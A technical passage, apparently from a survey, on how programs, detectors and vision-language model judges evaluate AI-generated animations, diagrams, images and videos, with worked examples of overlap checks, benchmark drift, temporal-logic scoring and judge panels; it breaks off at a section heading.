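Here Δx is the smaller of the two right edges minus the larger of the two left edges, and Δy is the smaller of the two top edges minus the larger of the two bottom edges. Suppose an equation's box runs from −1.5 to 1.5 horizontally and from −0.5 to 0.5 vertically, and a label's box runs from 1.1 to 3.1 and from 0 to 0.5. Then Δx = 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, Δy = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the overlap is 0.2. The label's area is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the equation's box covers 20% of it. SGA rates an overlap as medium if it covers more than 10% of either box and high if it covers more than 30%, so this one is medium. SGA also calculates the shortest move that would separate the boxes, which is to shift the label 0.4 to the right, and gives it to the language model along with the relevant lines of code.

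Many overlaps are intentional, such as a number inside a circle or a brace around a formula. SGA ignores an overlap if the description contains certain words, such as "on" or "slide", or if the code matches a known pattern, such as a frame drawn around an object. For moving objects, it samples 11 moments and reports only overlaps at the start or end of a motion.

The running example needs that last exception. If the square has sides of 100 pixels and turns around its centre, its corners reach 70.7 pixels from the centre, while the circle rests against an edge only 50 pixels away. Halfway through the turn, a corner cuts 20.7 pixels into the circle. A rule that objects must never overlap would reject every correct version of this clip. But the exception also means that SGA would ignore a moving label that crosses an equation and makes it unreadable for a second.

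### How much SGA improves a video

Lopez and colleagues added SGA to two systems that write teaching animations and tested it on 117 topics with four language models. They measured the results with their own Manim Visual Quality Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is also computed from the scene state. The score rose in seven of the eight combinations of system and model, with the largest gain for Code2Video with GPT-5.1, from 63.0 to 73.1.

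That score depends largely on the problems SGA repairs. The absence of overlaps counts for 25% and animations without lasting collisions for another 18%, so 43% of the score depends on SGA's own overlap test. Even so, a VLM critic that looked at rendered frames and suggested corrections scored higher than SGA in two of the eight combinations.

The researchers also compare the quality score with a VLM judge's ratings. For one set of unrepaired videos, the judge's rating was 95.4 out of 100 and the quality score was 63.8. The two scales measure different things, so this gap doesn't show that the judge overrated the videos. The quality score falls, for example, when the objects fill too much or too little of the screen. The rank correlation between the two scores is more informative. Across 24 combinations of system, model and repair method, it was 0.24, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).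 A high rating from the judge was therefore weak evidence of a good layout as SGA measures it.

Human ratings avoid this circularity. In a blind test, 25 participants preferred SGA's frames to the VLM critic's in 65.0% of comparisons, averaged over two questions with 45 ratings each. SGA's frames won 56.7% of comparisons on overlaps, with 30.0% tied, and 73.3% on keeping objects inside the picture.

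The advantage was smaller for whole videos. Raters comparing three versions preferred SGA's 38.5% of the time, the critic's 26.0% and the unrepaired one 24.0%. Collisions are easy to see in a still frame, but viewers of a video also care about pace and explanation, which SGA doesn't change.

SGA is also faster than the critic. With GPT-5.1, Code2Video took 6.4 minutes per video on its own, 6.8 with SGA and 8.8 with the critic, which can't run until a video has been rendered.

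### Recording the steps of an algorithm

In an animation of an algorithm, such as one that sorts a row of numbers, each step on screen must also match the step the algorithm would take. A language model that writes the animation directly has to predict those steps. In *ALGOGEN* (Liao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model instead writes a short Python program that runs the algorithm on an example and records every visible change. Fixed software then draws the animation from this record, called a trace.

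A trace contains the starting state and a list of changes, each linked to a line of pseudocode. Before anything is drawn, a validator checks that every change refers to an object that exists and has values of the right type. If a step highlights the ninth cell of an eight-cell array, the validator rejects the trace and sends the error to the language model, which can try up to three times to repair the trace.

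With ALGOGEN, three language models produced valid traces in 599 of 600 attempts (99.8%) on 200 programming problems. Without repairs, the rate was 91.0%. When a model wrote the Manim code directly, it produced a finished video for 82.5% of the problems. This comparison somewhat favors ALGOGEN, because a valid trace is still one stage short of a finished video.

A valid trace can still be wrong. A program may refer only to existing cells and use the right types throughout, but sort the numbers into the wrong order. Liao and colleagues used a language model to read the code and score the correctness of the algorithms. ALGOGEN averaged 99.2 out of 100, and the direct method averaged 87.0. For a stricter test, a program could compare the final row of the trace with a correctly sorted one, or compare every step with a trusted implementation. Liao and colleagues mention this possibility, but their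 reported scores don't come from such a test.

### Checking diagrams

A program that checks a still diagram can ignore timing, but it has to decide which shape a word refers to and how much error to allow. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) handles the first problem by using prompts that each describe two objects with distinct shapes and colours, so the checker can match "the purple square" to one element of the SVG file. The checker would need another way to choose if the picture had two purple squares. After matching the objects, it compares their centres to test direction and their areas to test overlap.

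*Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch* (2026) turns each stated relation into an expression that should equal zero and accepts results within a small tolerance. For example, two lines are perpendicular if their dot product is zero. But the dot product also depends on how long the lines are, so a fixed tolerance could pass a small drawing and fail an enlarged copy of it. Lines along (1, 0) and (0.01, 1) meet at 89.4 degrees and have a dot product of 0.01. Drawn 100 times larger, along (100, 0) and (1, 100), they meet at the same angle but have a dot product of 100.

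*HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on redrawing 2,507 diagrams from old mathematics books in TikZ, a drawing language used with LaTeX. A program then checks facts such as "C lies on the circle" in the finished drawing, wherever the model has put the circle. Some facts, such as one point lying between two others, still hold when the drawing is slightly inaccurate. Others, such as two lines being parallel or a line just touching a circle, need an explicit tolerance, which the benchmark scales to the drawing. The contact between the circle and the square also needs a tolerance.

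The best of the six models reproduced 59% of the facts, and the worst reproduced 20%. Most of the missing facts were due to code that produced no drawing.

HistGramBench still relies partly on VLM judgment. Printed plates have no source code, so two AI models from different companies had to agree on which facts each original shows. If both misread a plate, the program tests the wrong fact. When the program can't match a fact to the objects in the drawing, other models judge it. They give about a third of the verdicts on valid drawings.

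Simpler checks can run while a diagram is still being made. *CAGE* (2026) checks that the code runs, includes all required labels and connects the right parts, before a later stage improves the picture's appearance. The check doesn't cover changes made in that later stage. *GeoSVG-RL* (2026) applies spatial rules to box-and-arrow diagrams and uses the results to train the model that draws them. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026) explains that code is preferable in such cases because its labels, coordinates and relations are explicit, so a failure can be traced to a particular cause.

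Code that runs doesn't always produce a correct diagram. *MathVis* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 512 tasks from advanced mathematics to test this. GPT-6 Astra's code produced a usable picture 94.4% of the time, but only 30.7% of its pictures met every requirement. The requirements cover readability as well as mathematics, and the paper doesn't report how many pictures failed on mathematics alone.

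*MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts to check diagrams that image generators produce directly as pixels, which is harder. Each of the 420 problems has its own test, such as whether an angle has the right size. The scripts can't look up the angle, so they first find the lines with standard image processing. For counting, they use a trained object detector. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 53.7% right on the main set of 350 problems.

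The scripts agreed with human graders 95.4% of the time, but the 30 generators passed only about 10% of the main tests on average. If the graded pictures had a similar mix, a script that failed every picture would still have agreed with the graders about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues also checked by hand that the scripts caught deliberate violations, but they don't report sensitivity and specificity separately.

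### When the check tests the wrong thing

Checking an animation's source code does not necessarily verify the scene it produces. *ManiBench* (Oli, 2025) defines an alignment score for Manim animations as the weighted share of required events that appear at the right time, but its software estimates this score by searching the code for keywords. Llama-3.1-8B got a perfect 1.00, although only one of its 12 programs ran. Claude Sonnet 4 also got 1.00, and eight of its programs ran.

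The keyword search gives the same result every time, but it can't distinguish a working animation from a broken one that contains the right keywords. Oli describes the scores as cautious lower estimates and says that they can't confirm that an animation is correct. But the scores can be far too high, because the search gives credit for a keyword even when the event it describes never appears on screen.

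Even the scene state can differ from what a viewer sees. MoVer's predicates cover shape, colour, position and motion, but not visibility. A circle hidden behind a panel has the same coordinates as a visible one, so the running example could pass even if the circle were hidden. A VLM judge shown a rendered frame would probably notice that the circle was missing.

Bounding boxes cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. Take two circles with a radius of 50 pixels whose centres are 80 pixels apart horizontally and 80 vertically. Their boxes overlap in a square of 20 by 20 pixels. But the centres are √(80² + 80²) ≈ 113 pixels apart and the radii total 100, so the circles are about 13 pixels apart. The error is much worse for long diagonal lines, because a thin line's box can cover most of the screen. Comparing the true outlines would avoid these false alarms but take more computation.

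### What nobody wrote down

A specification also allows everything it doesn't forbid. The check for the circle only requires that a certain motion exist, so the clip passes even if the circle touches the square, waits a second and then flies off the screen. For this reason, Do and colleagues add unstated rules to FVScore, such as that objects must not vanish, but somebody has to think of each rule.

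Sometimes an animation passes the check but isn't what the user wanted, because the request was ambiguous. A user of MoVer asked for a blue square to rotate until it intersected a black one, intending it to swing around the black square in an arc. Instead, the blue square spun around its own centre while sliding in a straight line. The animation correctly passed the check because the prompt fit both movements. The user noticed the ambiguity and reworded the prompt, but an automatic system would have accepted the animation.

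Many subjects are hard to specify exactly. Wei and colleagues began with 8,114 mathematical statements and kept 512. They dropped 5,345 because they couldn't settle on one standard version to draw, and another 115 because they couldn't establish enough evidence to verify the picture. High scores on the remaining tasks would therefore be weak evidence about the kinds of picture that were dropped. Wei and colleagues also warn that their programs may reject a correct picture in an unexpected form. For animation, Ma and Agrawala give the example "Make the rectangle dance", which has no obvious set of directions and distances.

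Clarity and truth are even harder for code to check. SGA can't test whether a label appears at the same moment as the shape it names, and Lopez and colleagues warn that a video with no overlaps can still present a false theorem. In *MathVis*, programs check properties such as whether a curve winds around a point the right number of times, but experts decide whether a reader can easily tell which formula belongs to which curve. They give half marks when the connection is there but takes effort to find.

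## What can be measured when only the pixels exist?

A program that checks pixel-generated content must first estimate the scene state. An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing it recognizes and gives a confidence score for the label. A segmenter marks which pixels belong to an object, and a tracker follows points or objects from frame to frame. The program can also use optical flow, as in the SpookyBench border experiment. It can then apply a rule as exact as MoVer's, but the estimates it checks may be wrong.

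### A cup, a plate and two boxes

Suppose the prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, test such prompts by comparing the centres of the two detected boxes. If x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is its width, the cup is left of the plate when

x(cup) < x(plate) − 0.1 × (w(cup) + w(plate)).

The last term is a margin, included because people don't see one object as left of another when the two almost coincide. Ghosh and colleagues chose the factor 0.1 because it gave the best agreement with people's judgments.

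If the cup's box runs from 200 to 300 pixels and the plate's from 320 to 620, the centres are at 250 and 470, and the margin is 0.1 × (100 + 300) = 40. The picture passes because 250 is less than 470 − 40 = 430, and it would still pass if every edge were off by 20 pixels. A wrong label is a much more serious error. If the detector calls the plate a frisbee, the program finds no plate and fails the picture, even though both boxes are in the right place. GenEval's own detector couldn't check this prompt, because it recognizes only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs, and these include cups but not plates.

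Boxes can also describe a scene poorly. Suppose a suitcase 300 pixels tall stands under a table 400 pixels tall. The table's box includes its legs and the space between them, so the two centres are only 50 pixels apart vertically. The margin is 0.1 × (400 + 300) = 70 pixels, so the rule rejects the picture even though it is correct.

Checking whether two shapes touch requires far more precision than checking which one is on the left. In the running example, suppose a detector locates the circle's right edge and the square's left edge with independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The error in the measured gap has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 pixels. The half-pixel tolerance that works for source code would reject about 91% of the clips in which the shapes really touch. A tolerance of 8.3 pixels would accept 95% of those clips, but also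 about 84% of those in which the circle stops 4 pixels short.

### How GenEval drifted away from people

GenEval applies its rules to 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. For colours, the program crops the picture to the detected object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify the colour.

Some of its settings had to be fitted to human answers. The detector tended to draw too many boxes when a picture contained several objects of the same kind. Raising its minimum confidence for counting prompts from 0.3 to 0.9 increased agreement with human graders from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.65.

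In 2023, GenEval's judgments matched people's on 83% of 1,200 pictures, and two people agreed with each other on 88%. For object positions, GenEval matched people 82% of the time, and two people agreed 80% of the time. Part of the agreement on positions was easy to reach, because even the best generator in the study placed objects correctly in only 15% of its pictures.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, repeated the comparison with eight generators released over about three years. Three people judged each picture, for a total of more than 23,000 judgments. These are the scores for six of the generators, from the original prompts:

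| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval scores Gemini 17.7 points too low. If the human majority is right, GenEval rejected at least 19% of Gemini's correct pictures, and at least 72% of the Gemini pictures it rejected were correct. It also wrongly ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked Gemini first, narrowly ahead of Qwen-Image.

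Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval's program stayed the same while the images it scored changed. Its detector was trained on COCO photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It recognized the table that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated but labelled Bagel's table a bench. Bagel also generated a toothbrush above a bus, as requested, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes mostly appear in bathrooms or people's hands, and things in the sky are often birds.

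Ghosh and colleagues noticed in 2023 that the detector made mistakes on clip art. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness with artistic styles, and that graders built from several specialized models accumulate the errors of each.

Some of the 17.7 points may not be drift. In the original study, the generator IF-XL scored 0.72 with human raters and 0.61 on GenEval, so at least one model had a gap of about 11 points from the start. Human scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 also differed between the two studies, at 57% in 2023 and 42.5% in 2025. The studies used different questions and different samples of images. But these differences don't easily explain why the gap grew within the 2025 study, because its raters answered the same questions about every generator.

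A later audit supports this. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) built a system that generates a picture, checks it against a list of requirements, and edits or replaces it until it passes. GenEval rejected 227 of the system's final pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of those (84%) met the requirements. For positions, it judged that 32 of 36 did.

However, the auditor was also a VLM, and one that approved every picture would have counted 100% of the rejections as wrong. The audit covered only rejected pictures, so it doesn't measure how many faulty pictures GenEval accepted. Its result is believable mainly because human judgments of Gemini's pictures imply a similar share of wrong rejections.

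### Soft-TIFA and its VLM

Kamath and colleagues replaced both the prompts and the grader. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each containing three to ten requirements, which they call atoms. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms: two objects, two counts, two attributes and one relation.

The new grader, Soft-TIFA, uses separate questions like the older TIFA, but it generates them from templates so that no requirement gets lost. It also records the probability that the VLM Qwen3-VL assigns to each correct answer, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. For one picture of the bicycles and cows, the model assigned almost no probability to the two correct counts and 0.99 to each of the other five correct answers. The average of the seven probabilities, 0.71, estimates the share of requirements met. To estimate whether the whole picture is correct, Kamath and colleagues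 use the geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the probabilities, which is 0.01 for this picture.

The geometric version of Soft-TIFA has an AUC of 0.945 against human verdicts on whole pictures, compared with 0.916 for TIFA and 0.924 for VQAScore, which asks a single question about the entire prompt. With VQAScore, each of three successive Qwen models became less accurate on pictures from generators released after it, while Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy. Kamath and colleagues suggest that answers to simple questions are less affected by changes in how pictures look, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may drift too.

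Scores with a high AUC can still be wrong. People judged 31.0% of Gemini's pictures fully correct, but their Soft-TIFA score was 44.6. This error of 13.6 points is nearly as large as GenEval's worst, which was in the opposite direction and on easier prompts. One reason for the error is that Soft-TIFA takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each requirement, which isn't the probability that all of them hold. Suppose a judge gives three requirements of the circle-and-square clip a probability of 0.99 and the fourth 0.2. If the answers are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.19, but the geometric mean is 0.66.

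For single requirements, Gemini averages 82.8 under Soft-TIFA, close to its human score of 84.4. The main exception is verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", for which four recent generators averaged 65.0 from people but only 31.4 from Soft-TIFA. The VLM was much stricter than people on these relations, and a static picture of one animal chasing another has no exact definition in boxes or pixels.

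### Detectors that can answer "uncertain"

EPIC's checks avoid some of GenEval's problems. EPIC translates a prompt once into a fixed list of requirements, then tests most of them with detectors, segmentation masks and depth estimates. It marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or uncertain, and counts only "satisfied" as a pass.

For another audit, Mun and colleagues drew 1,000 of these decisions from more than 32,000. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each requirement from the picture without access to EPIC's answer.

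| Requirement | Passes that were right | Met requirements that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| Attribute, such as colour | 98.5% | 51.0% |
| Spatial relation | 94.3% | 57.9% |
| Action or role | 80.9% | 36.7% |
| All kinds | 91.7% | 61.8% |

EPIC's checks are therefore fairly trustworthy when they pass something, but they often fail to confirm a requirement that the picture meets. If the errors were independent, a picture that meets four requirements would pass all four checks only about 15% of the time (0.618⁴). These missed confirmations mostly waste computation in a system that can retry, but a benchmark that counts "uncertain" as a failure would underrate good generators. The rates also depend on the judgment of a VLM auditor, which no person checked.

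The list of requirements can be wrong before any detector runs. According to the same auditor, EPIC's translation kept every requirement for 98% of the GenEval 2 prompts, which follow templates, but for only 74% of the prompts in DrawBench, a more varied collection.

Still, the detectors were useful. When Mun and colleagues replaced them with a VLM that checked the requirements, the final pictures' Soft-TIFA score fell from 71.5 to 63.7. Soft-TIFA relies on a VLM too, so this is weaker evidence than human grades would be. People who compared EPIC's DrawBench pictures with those of four other methods showed no significant preference for or against EPIC's on how well the pictures matched their prompts.

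### Motion signals in robot videos

Video makes it possible to measure things that a still picture can't show, such as speed, acceleration and whether objects vanish. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these measurements add to VLMs' answers. It used 439 robot videos, each about five seconds long, from four video generators. A member of the research team rated each video for physical plausibility, labelled any violations, and recorded whether the robot completed its task.

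Software measured motion by computing optical flow and the differences between frames, and by tracking up to 120 points from the first frame onward. It subtracted each frame's typical motion to remove camera movement. One of the most useful signals was a tracked point disappearing in the middle of the picture rather than at its border, which may mean that an object has vanished.

Ten open-weight VLMs answered questions about the same videos. For violations, they chose the best description of the main problem from a list that included "no physics problem". The researchers used the probability of an answer as its score and combined it with five motion signals. They chose the signals and their weight on one part of the videos and tested them on the rest. These are the AUCs:

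| Human label | Average VLM | Signals alone | Average VLM with signals | All ten VLMs with signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violation | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Task completed | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Stated property followed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Adding the motion signals raised the average VLM's AUC on violations from 0.58 to 0.72, but the signals alone reached 0.70. The VLM contributed more to judging whether the robot had completed its task, which depends on recognizing what the task was.

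The comparison favours the signals in two ways. The researchers fitted the signals to human labels, while the VLMs answered without such training. The software also sampled eight frames per second, about 40 per video, while most of the VLMs received only eight frames in total. If an object vanished and returned between two of those eight frames, the VLM's input would not show the disappearance, but the tracker could still detect it.

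Part of the success may also come from identifying which generator made a video. On ordinary prompts, people rated the plausibility of MAGI's videos at 3.33 out of 4 on average, and Wan 2.2's at 1.83. The robots in MAGI's videos often hardly moved, and a nearly still video breaks few physical laws. Any signal that detects stillness will therefore tend to favour MAGI, the generator with the best ratings.

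Milkey and colleagues tested a baseline that scores each video using only its generator's average rating. On the 119 videos whose prompts stated a hidden property, such as tea as thick as molasses, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.72 for both plausibility and task completion, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 for the full system. Among videos from the same generator, the baseline's AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, while the full system reached 0.67 for plausibility on the hidden-property videos and 0.76 for task completion. The system therefore detects real differences between videos, but its overall scores overstate this ability.

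The evidence is even weaker for the hidden property itself. The signals scored 0.69 against the baseline's 0.68, so they may have done little more than tell the generators apart. Of the 47 plausible-looking videos with a stated property, people found that 34 did not show it. In one, tea that was supposed to be as thick as molasses poured like water. A tracker can measure how fast the tea moves, but checking that speed requires a rule for how fast thick tea should move.

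### Asking about specific errors

A better question helped some VLMs as much as the measurements did. The usual question was how physically plausible the video was. The new one included instructions to ignore whether the robot succeeded and how much motion there was, and to count only errors such as objects passing through each other, vanishing, floating, or moving without being touched.

On the 320 videos without a hidden property, the new question raised the plausibility AUC of Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.55 to 0.75 and that of InternVL3-14B from 0.51 to 0.71. It helped eight of the ten models, while Gemma-3-12B got slightly worse and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B stayed the same. Qwen3-VL-32B also improved from 0.645 to 0.720 on 926 videos from another benchmark, VideoPhy-2, so the effect isn't limited to robot videos.

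Once Qwen3-VL-32B was asked the better question, adding motion signals no longer improved its plausibility scores on ordinary prompts. Its AUC was 0.75 without them and 0.74 with them. So the value of adding measurements depends on the model and on what it was asked. A developer who compares a tracker with a VLM that was asked a vague question may overrate the tracker.

A VLM that detects a violation may not identify what kind it is. When the models classified violations by kind, their average AUC was between 0.53 and 0.58 for most kinds, but 0.82 for liquids. Two-thirds of the videos with violations had more than one kind, which makes the task harder.

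Milkey and colleagues also cite GeoPhys, a 2026 study in which VLM judges detected physical violations at a rate near chance. A score computed from an image encoder's internal representations did better, without extra training. The judges' near-chance performance is consistent with PhysicsLENS, where many models scored close to 0.5 on the standard question.

### Formulas about the order of events

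A tracker can supply times and positions, but many requirements concern events that are hard to describe as coordinates, such as a cyclist signalling before turning. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeuS-V, which uses a VLM to interpret the frames and a program to check the order of events.

1. A language model turns the prompt into short propositions and a formula in temporal logic, with time operators like those in FVScore. For the running example, the formula could be (¬turned) U touching, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until".
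2. A VLM looks at three frames at a time and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
3. A program builds a chain of possible states from these probabilities. If "touching" has a probability of 0.9 and "turned" has 0.2, the state in which the circle touches an unturned square has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.
4. Software called a model checker computes the probability that a path through the chain satisfies the formula.

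NeuS-V then converts this probability into a score by comparing it with the probabilities for many other videos. It repeats the procedure with formulas for objects, spatial relations, actions and the whole prompt, and averages the results.

The logic is exact, so the score depends on how well the VLM reads the frames. Sharan and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings for videos from four generators, using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

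| VLM | Frames at a time | Gen-3 | Pika | T2V-Turbo-v2 | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 3 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| InternVL2-8B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

With the weaker VLM and single frames, agreement with people nearly vanished, although the method of checking the formulas was the same. The logic did seem to help when the readings were good enough. Two set-ups in which VLMs answered ordinary yes/no questions agreed less well with people than the main test did, but they also used different VLMs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logic.

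In another test, NeuS-V gave real videos an average score of 0.82 with their own captions and 0.30 with the wrong ones, which shows that it can detect a mismatch in content. But a wrong caption usually names different objects, so the test provides little evidence about whether NeuS-V can detect events in the wrong order.

### What happens when the probabilities multiply

Do and colleagues found that NeuS-V agreed only weakly with people on public benchmarks, which they attribute to how it combines probabilities. Suppose a square must stay blue throughout a clip, and a VLM assigns a 95% probability to this in each of 30 frames. Multiplying the values gives 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, even though the clip has no fault. With 60 frames, the result would be 0.05. The calculation treats the uncertainty in each frame as independent, although the same shadow may cause it in many neighbouring frames.

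FVScore, the paper's own system, averages the confidence for "always", so a clip with 0.95 in every frame scores 0.95 at any length. But the average barely changes when a single frame is wrong. If the square turns red in one of the 30 frames and the confidence there drops to 0.05, the average is still 0.92. Multiplication would lower the result from 0.21 to 0.01, which separates the two clips much more clearly, although both scores are low.

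For "eventually", FVScore takes the highest confidence in any frame, so one misread frame can make an event appear to have happened. For "until", it takes the lowest confidence along the way, which suits the running example because a single frame that clearly shows an early turn lowers the score.

Its last step is riskier when exact timing matters. A vision-language model decides which violations people would find significant, using up to 20 examples of each kind, and removes the rest from the score. Do and colleagues added this step to match human ratings, and they report correlations with those ratings up to 17% higher than earlier evaluators achieved for prompt matching and up to 26% higher for physical plausibility. But a viewer may not notice a square that turns a fifth of a second early. If the model classes that error as negligible, the score will leave it out even though an earlier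 check correctly detected it.

*Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation* (2026) hides the expected order of events from the VLM. The VLM labels 21 evenly spaced frames one at a time, using the definitions of the propositions but without seeing the neighbouring frames or the schedule the video was supposed to follow. A program then tests the labels against the specification. Withholding the schedule and neighbouring frames removes the hint that an ordinary judge gets from the prompt and prevents the VLM from labelling a frame according to what should come next.

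In a six-second clip, 21 frames are 0.3 seconds apart, so the chance that one falls within the 0.2 seconds of early turning is about 67%, compared with 27% for eight frames. The VLM would still have to notice a small tilt in that frame. An optimistic version of the score also gives unclear labels whatever values satisfy the specification, so it would not count a frame with an unclear tilt as a violation.

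A formula can also help repair a video. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses NeuS-V's results to choose which frames to edit and what to change, without retraining the generator. If the VLM has misread a frame, the edit may damage a part that was correct.

### Tasks with a known solution

Measurement is easier when the developer knows what the video has to show. Suppose a generator receives a picture of a maze and has to move a red dot to the exit. The developer has the map, so a program only needs to find the red pixels in each frame and compare their position with the walls. VBVR-Pro also uses hand-written programs to score finished videos.

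The program has to check the whole route, because a dot that passes through a wall can still end in the right place. The rule in *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) suits such tasks because it requires every frame to obey the constraints and at least one frame to reach the goal. In temporal logic, these are an "always" condition and an "eventually" condition. However, the benchmark uses a model to check both, so an exact rule again depends on what a model detects in the frames.

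A program that checks the maze would avoid that dependence, but it would rely on assumptions about the drawing. If the generator turns the dot orange halfway through, a program that searches for red pixels loses the dot and marks a correct route as wrong. If the generator shifts the whole maze by 20 pixels, the stored map no longer matches the image, and a dot that stays in the corridor appears to cross a wall. The program can correct for the shift by locating the maze's corners in every frame, but then its verdict also depends on locating them correctly.

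## How well do graders work that combine models, measurements and people?

Programs and VLM judges fail in different ways, so some developers combine them. Others try to make the VLM judge more reliable. They have tried pairwise comparison, which made judges miss planted errors less often, and motion signals, which helped with robot videos. They have also tried giving the judge better frames, using more judges and fitting the criteria to each judge.

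### Looking twice

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, test video generators on 27 kinds of task, such as driving a toy car through a maze or untangling cables. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looks at two frames per second and decides whether the video reached the goal fully, partly or not at all, which gives 1, 0.5 or 0. It also checks a list of rules, for example that the car never passes through a wall:

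1. The judge goes through the video at four frames per second, in windows of ten frames. It describes any violations and lists frames that need a closer look.
2. Software samples the time around those frames again at eight frames per second, and the judge repeats the check.
3. A final request, which contains the judge's comments but no frames, merges duplicate reports and counts the violations of each rule.

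A rule with *x* violations scores 1/(*x* + 1). The program averages these scores and multiplies the result by the score for reaching the goal. The multiplication keeps a motionless video from scoring well.

The prompt also forbids the judge from reporting events it only infers happened between two frames. For a possible collision, the judge must instead list the frames on either side so that the second pass can examine the gap.

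In the running example, a first pass at four frames per second has an 80% chance of catching the 0.2 seconds in which the square turns too early, compared with 27% for eight frames spread over the whole clip. Eight frames per second would always catch it, but the judge gets that rate only for parts of the clip it has flagged. If the first pass misses those 0.2 seconds, its next frame still provides a clue, because it comes at most 0.05 seconds after contact and shows the square tilted by about 20 degrees, while a correct clip would show less than 5.

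He and colleagues compared the scores with more than 1,100 human preferences between pairs of videos. Here, the AUC measures how well the difference between two videos' scores predicts which one people preferred.

| Judge | AUC | Pairs judged as people did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full method | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| Without the adaptive frame rate | 0.772 | 69.5% |
| Without the ten-frame windows | 0.753 | 68.3% |
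| Full method with GPT-5 mini | 0.690 | 64.3% |
| Full method with Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.624 | 59.1% |
| Full method with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.478 | 47.9% |

Both parts of the method helped, but the choice of model mattered much more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same procedure did no better than guessing. All the models tested were fairly cheap. The prompts may also happen to suit Gemini, since the best prompt for one judge in the grid-world tests was the worst for another.

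Even the full method got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. The pairs were easier than average, because He and colleagues removed those on which two annotators contradicted each other. Agreement was lowest for tasks about how things connect or enclose one another, such as untangling cables (AUC 0.731).

The score works better for ranking videos than for deciding whether to accept one. If the running example has four rules and the square breaks one of them once, the clip still scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, provided the judge marks the goal as reached. The best generator, Seedance 2.0, averaged 51.0 out of 100, but according to the same judge, only 14.0% of its videos reached the goal without breaking a rule.

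### More judges

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, tested whether several models together judge written answers to questions about videos more reliably than one model does. Several models rated each answer from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings, and GPT-4o then read these reviews and gave the final rating. In another version, GPT-4o saw reviews only from the models that had been most reliable on that category of question.

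The table shows agreement with a reference rating, measured by a form of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. The first column averages the benchmark's 11 categories.

| Final judge | All categories | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o with all reviews | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o with selected reviews | 0.30 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o did best when it read no reviews. Some reviewers were very poor. On a second dataset, for example, Video-LLaVA gave 3,917 of 4,000 answers a 4. Selecting the reviewers recovered only part of the loss. In five of the 11 categories, the figures with selected reviews are identical to those with all reviews, so the selection seems to have changed nothing there. In the other six, agreement averaged 0.42 with selected reviews, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o alone.

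The experiment is limited evidence about graders of animation. The models are old, and the reference ratings came from a debate between language models that had the correct answers but not the videos. One debater was a text-only GPT-4o, which may have favoured GPT-4o as a judge. Liu and Zhang also tested a judge that reads other opinions instead of a vote, and those opinions can mislead the judge.

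Voting avoids that influence, but it can't remove errors that the judges share. Suppose each of three judges detects the early turn 80% of the time when a frame shows it, and otherwise passes the clip. If all three receive the same eight frames, one judge catches 21% of the faulty clips and a majority vote catches 24%. The vote corrects some individual misses, but in 73% of the faulty clips none of the eight frames shows the turn.

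Giving each judge different frames makes a majority vote worse. If the three sets of frames are offset by 0.25 seconds, there is an 80% chance that exactly one judge gets a frame from the overlap, and no chance that more than one does. The two judges who didn't see the overlap then outvote the one who did. A rule that fails the clip if any judge objects would catch 64% of the faulty clips, but it would also fail more correct ones. If each judge wrongly fails 5% of correct clips and the errors are independent, the panel fails 14% of them.

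### Criteria fitted to the judge

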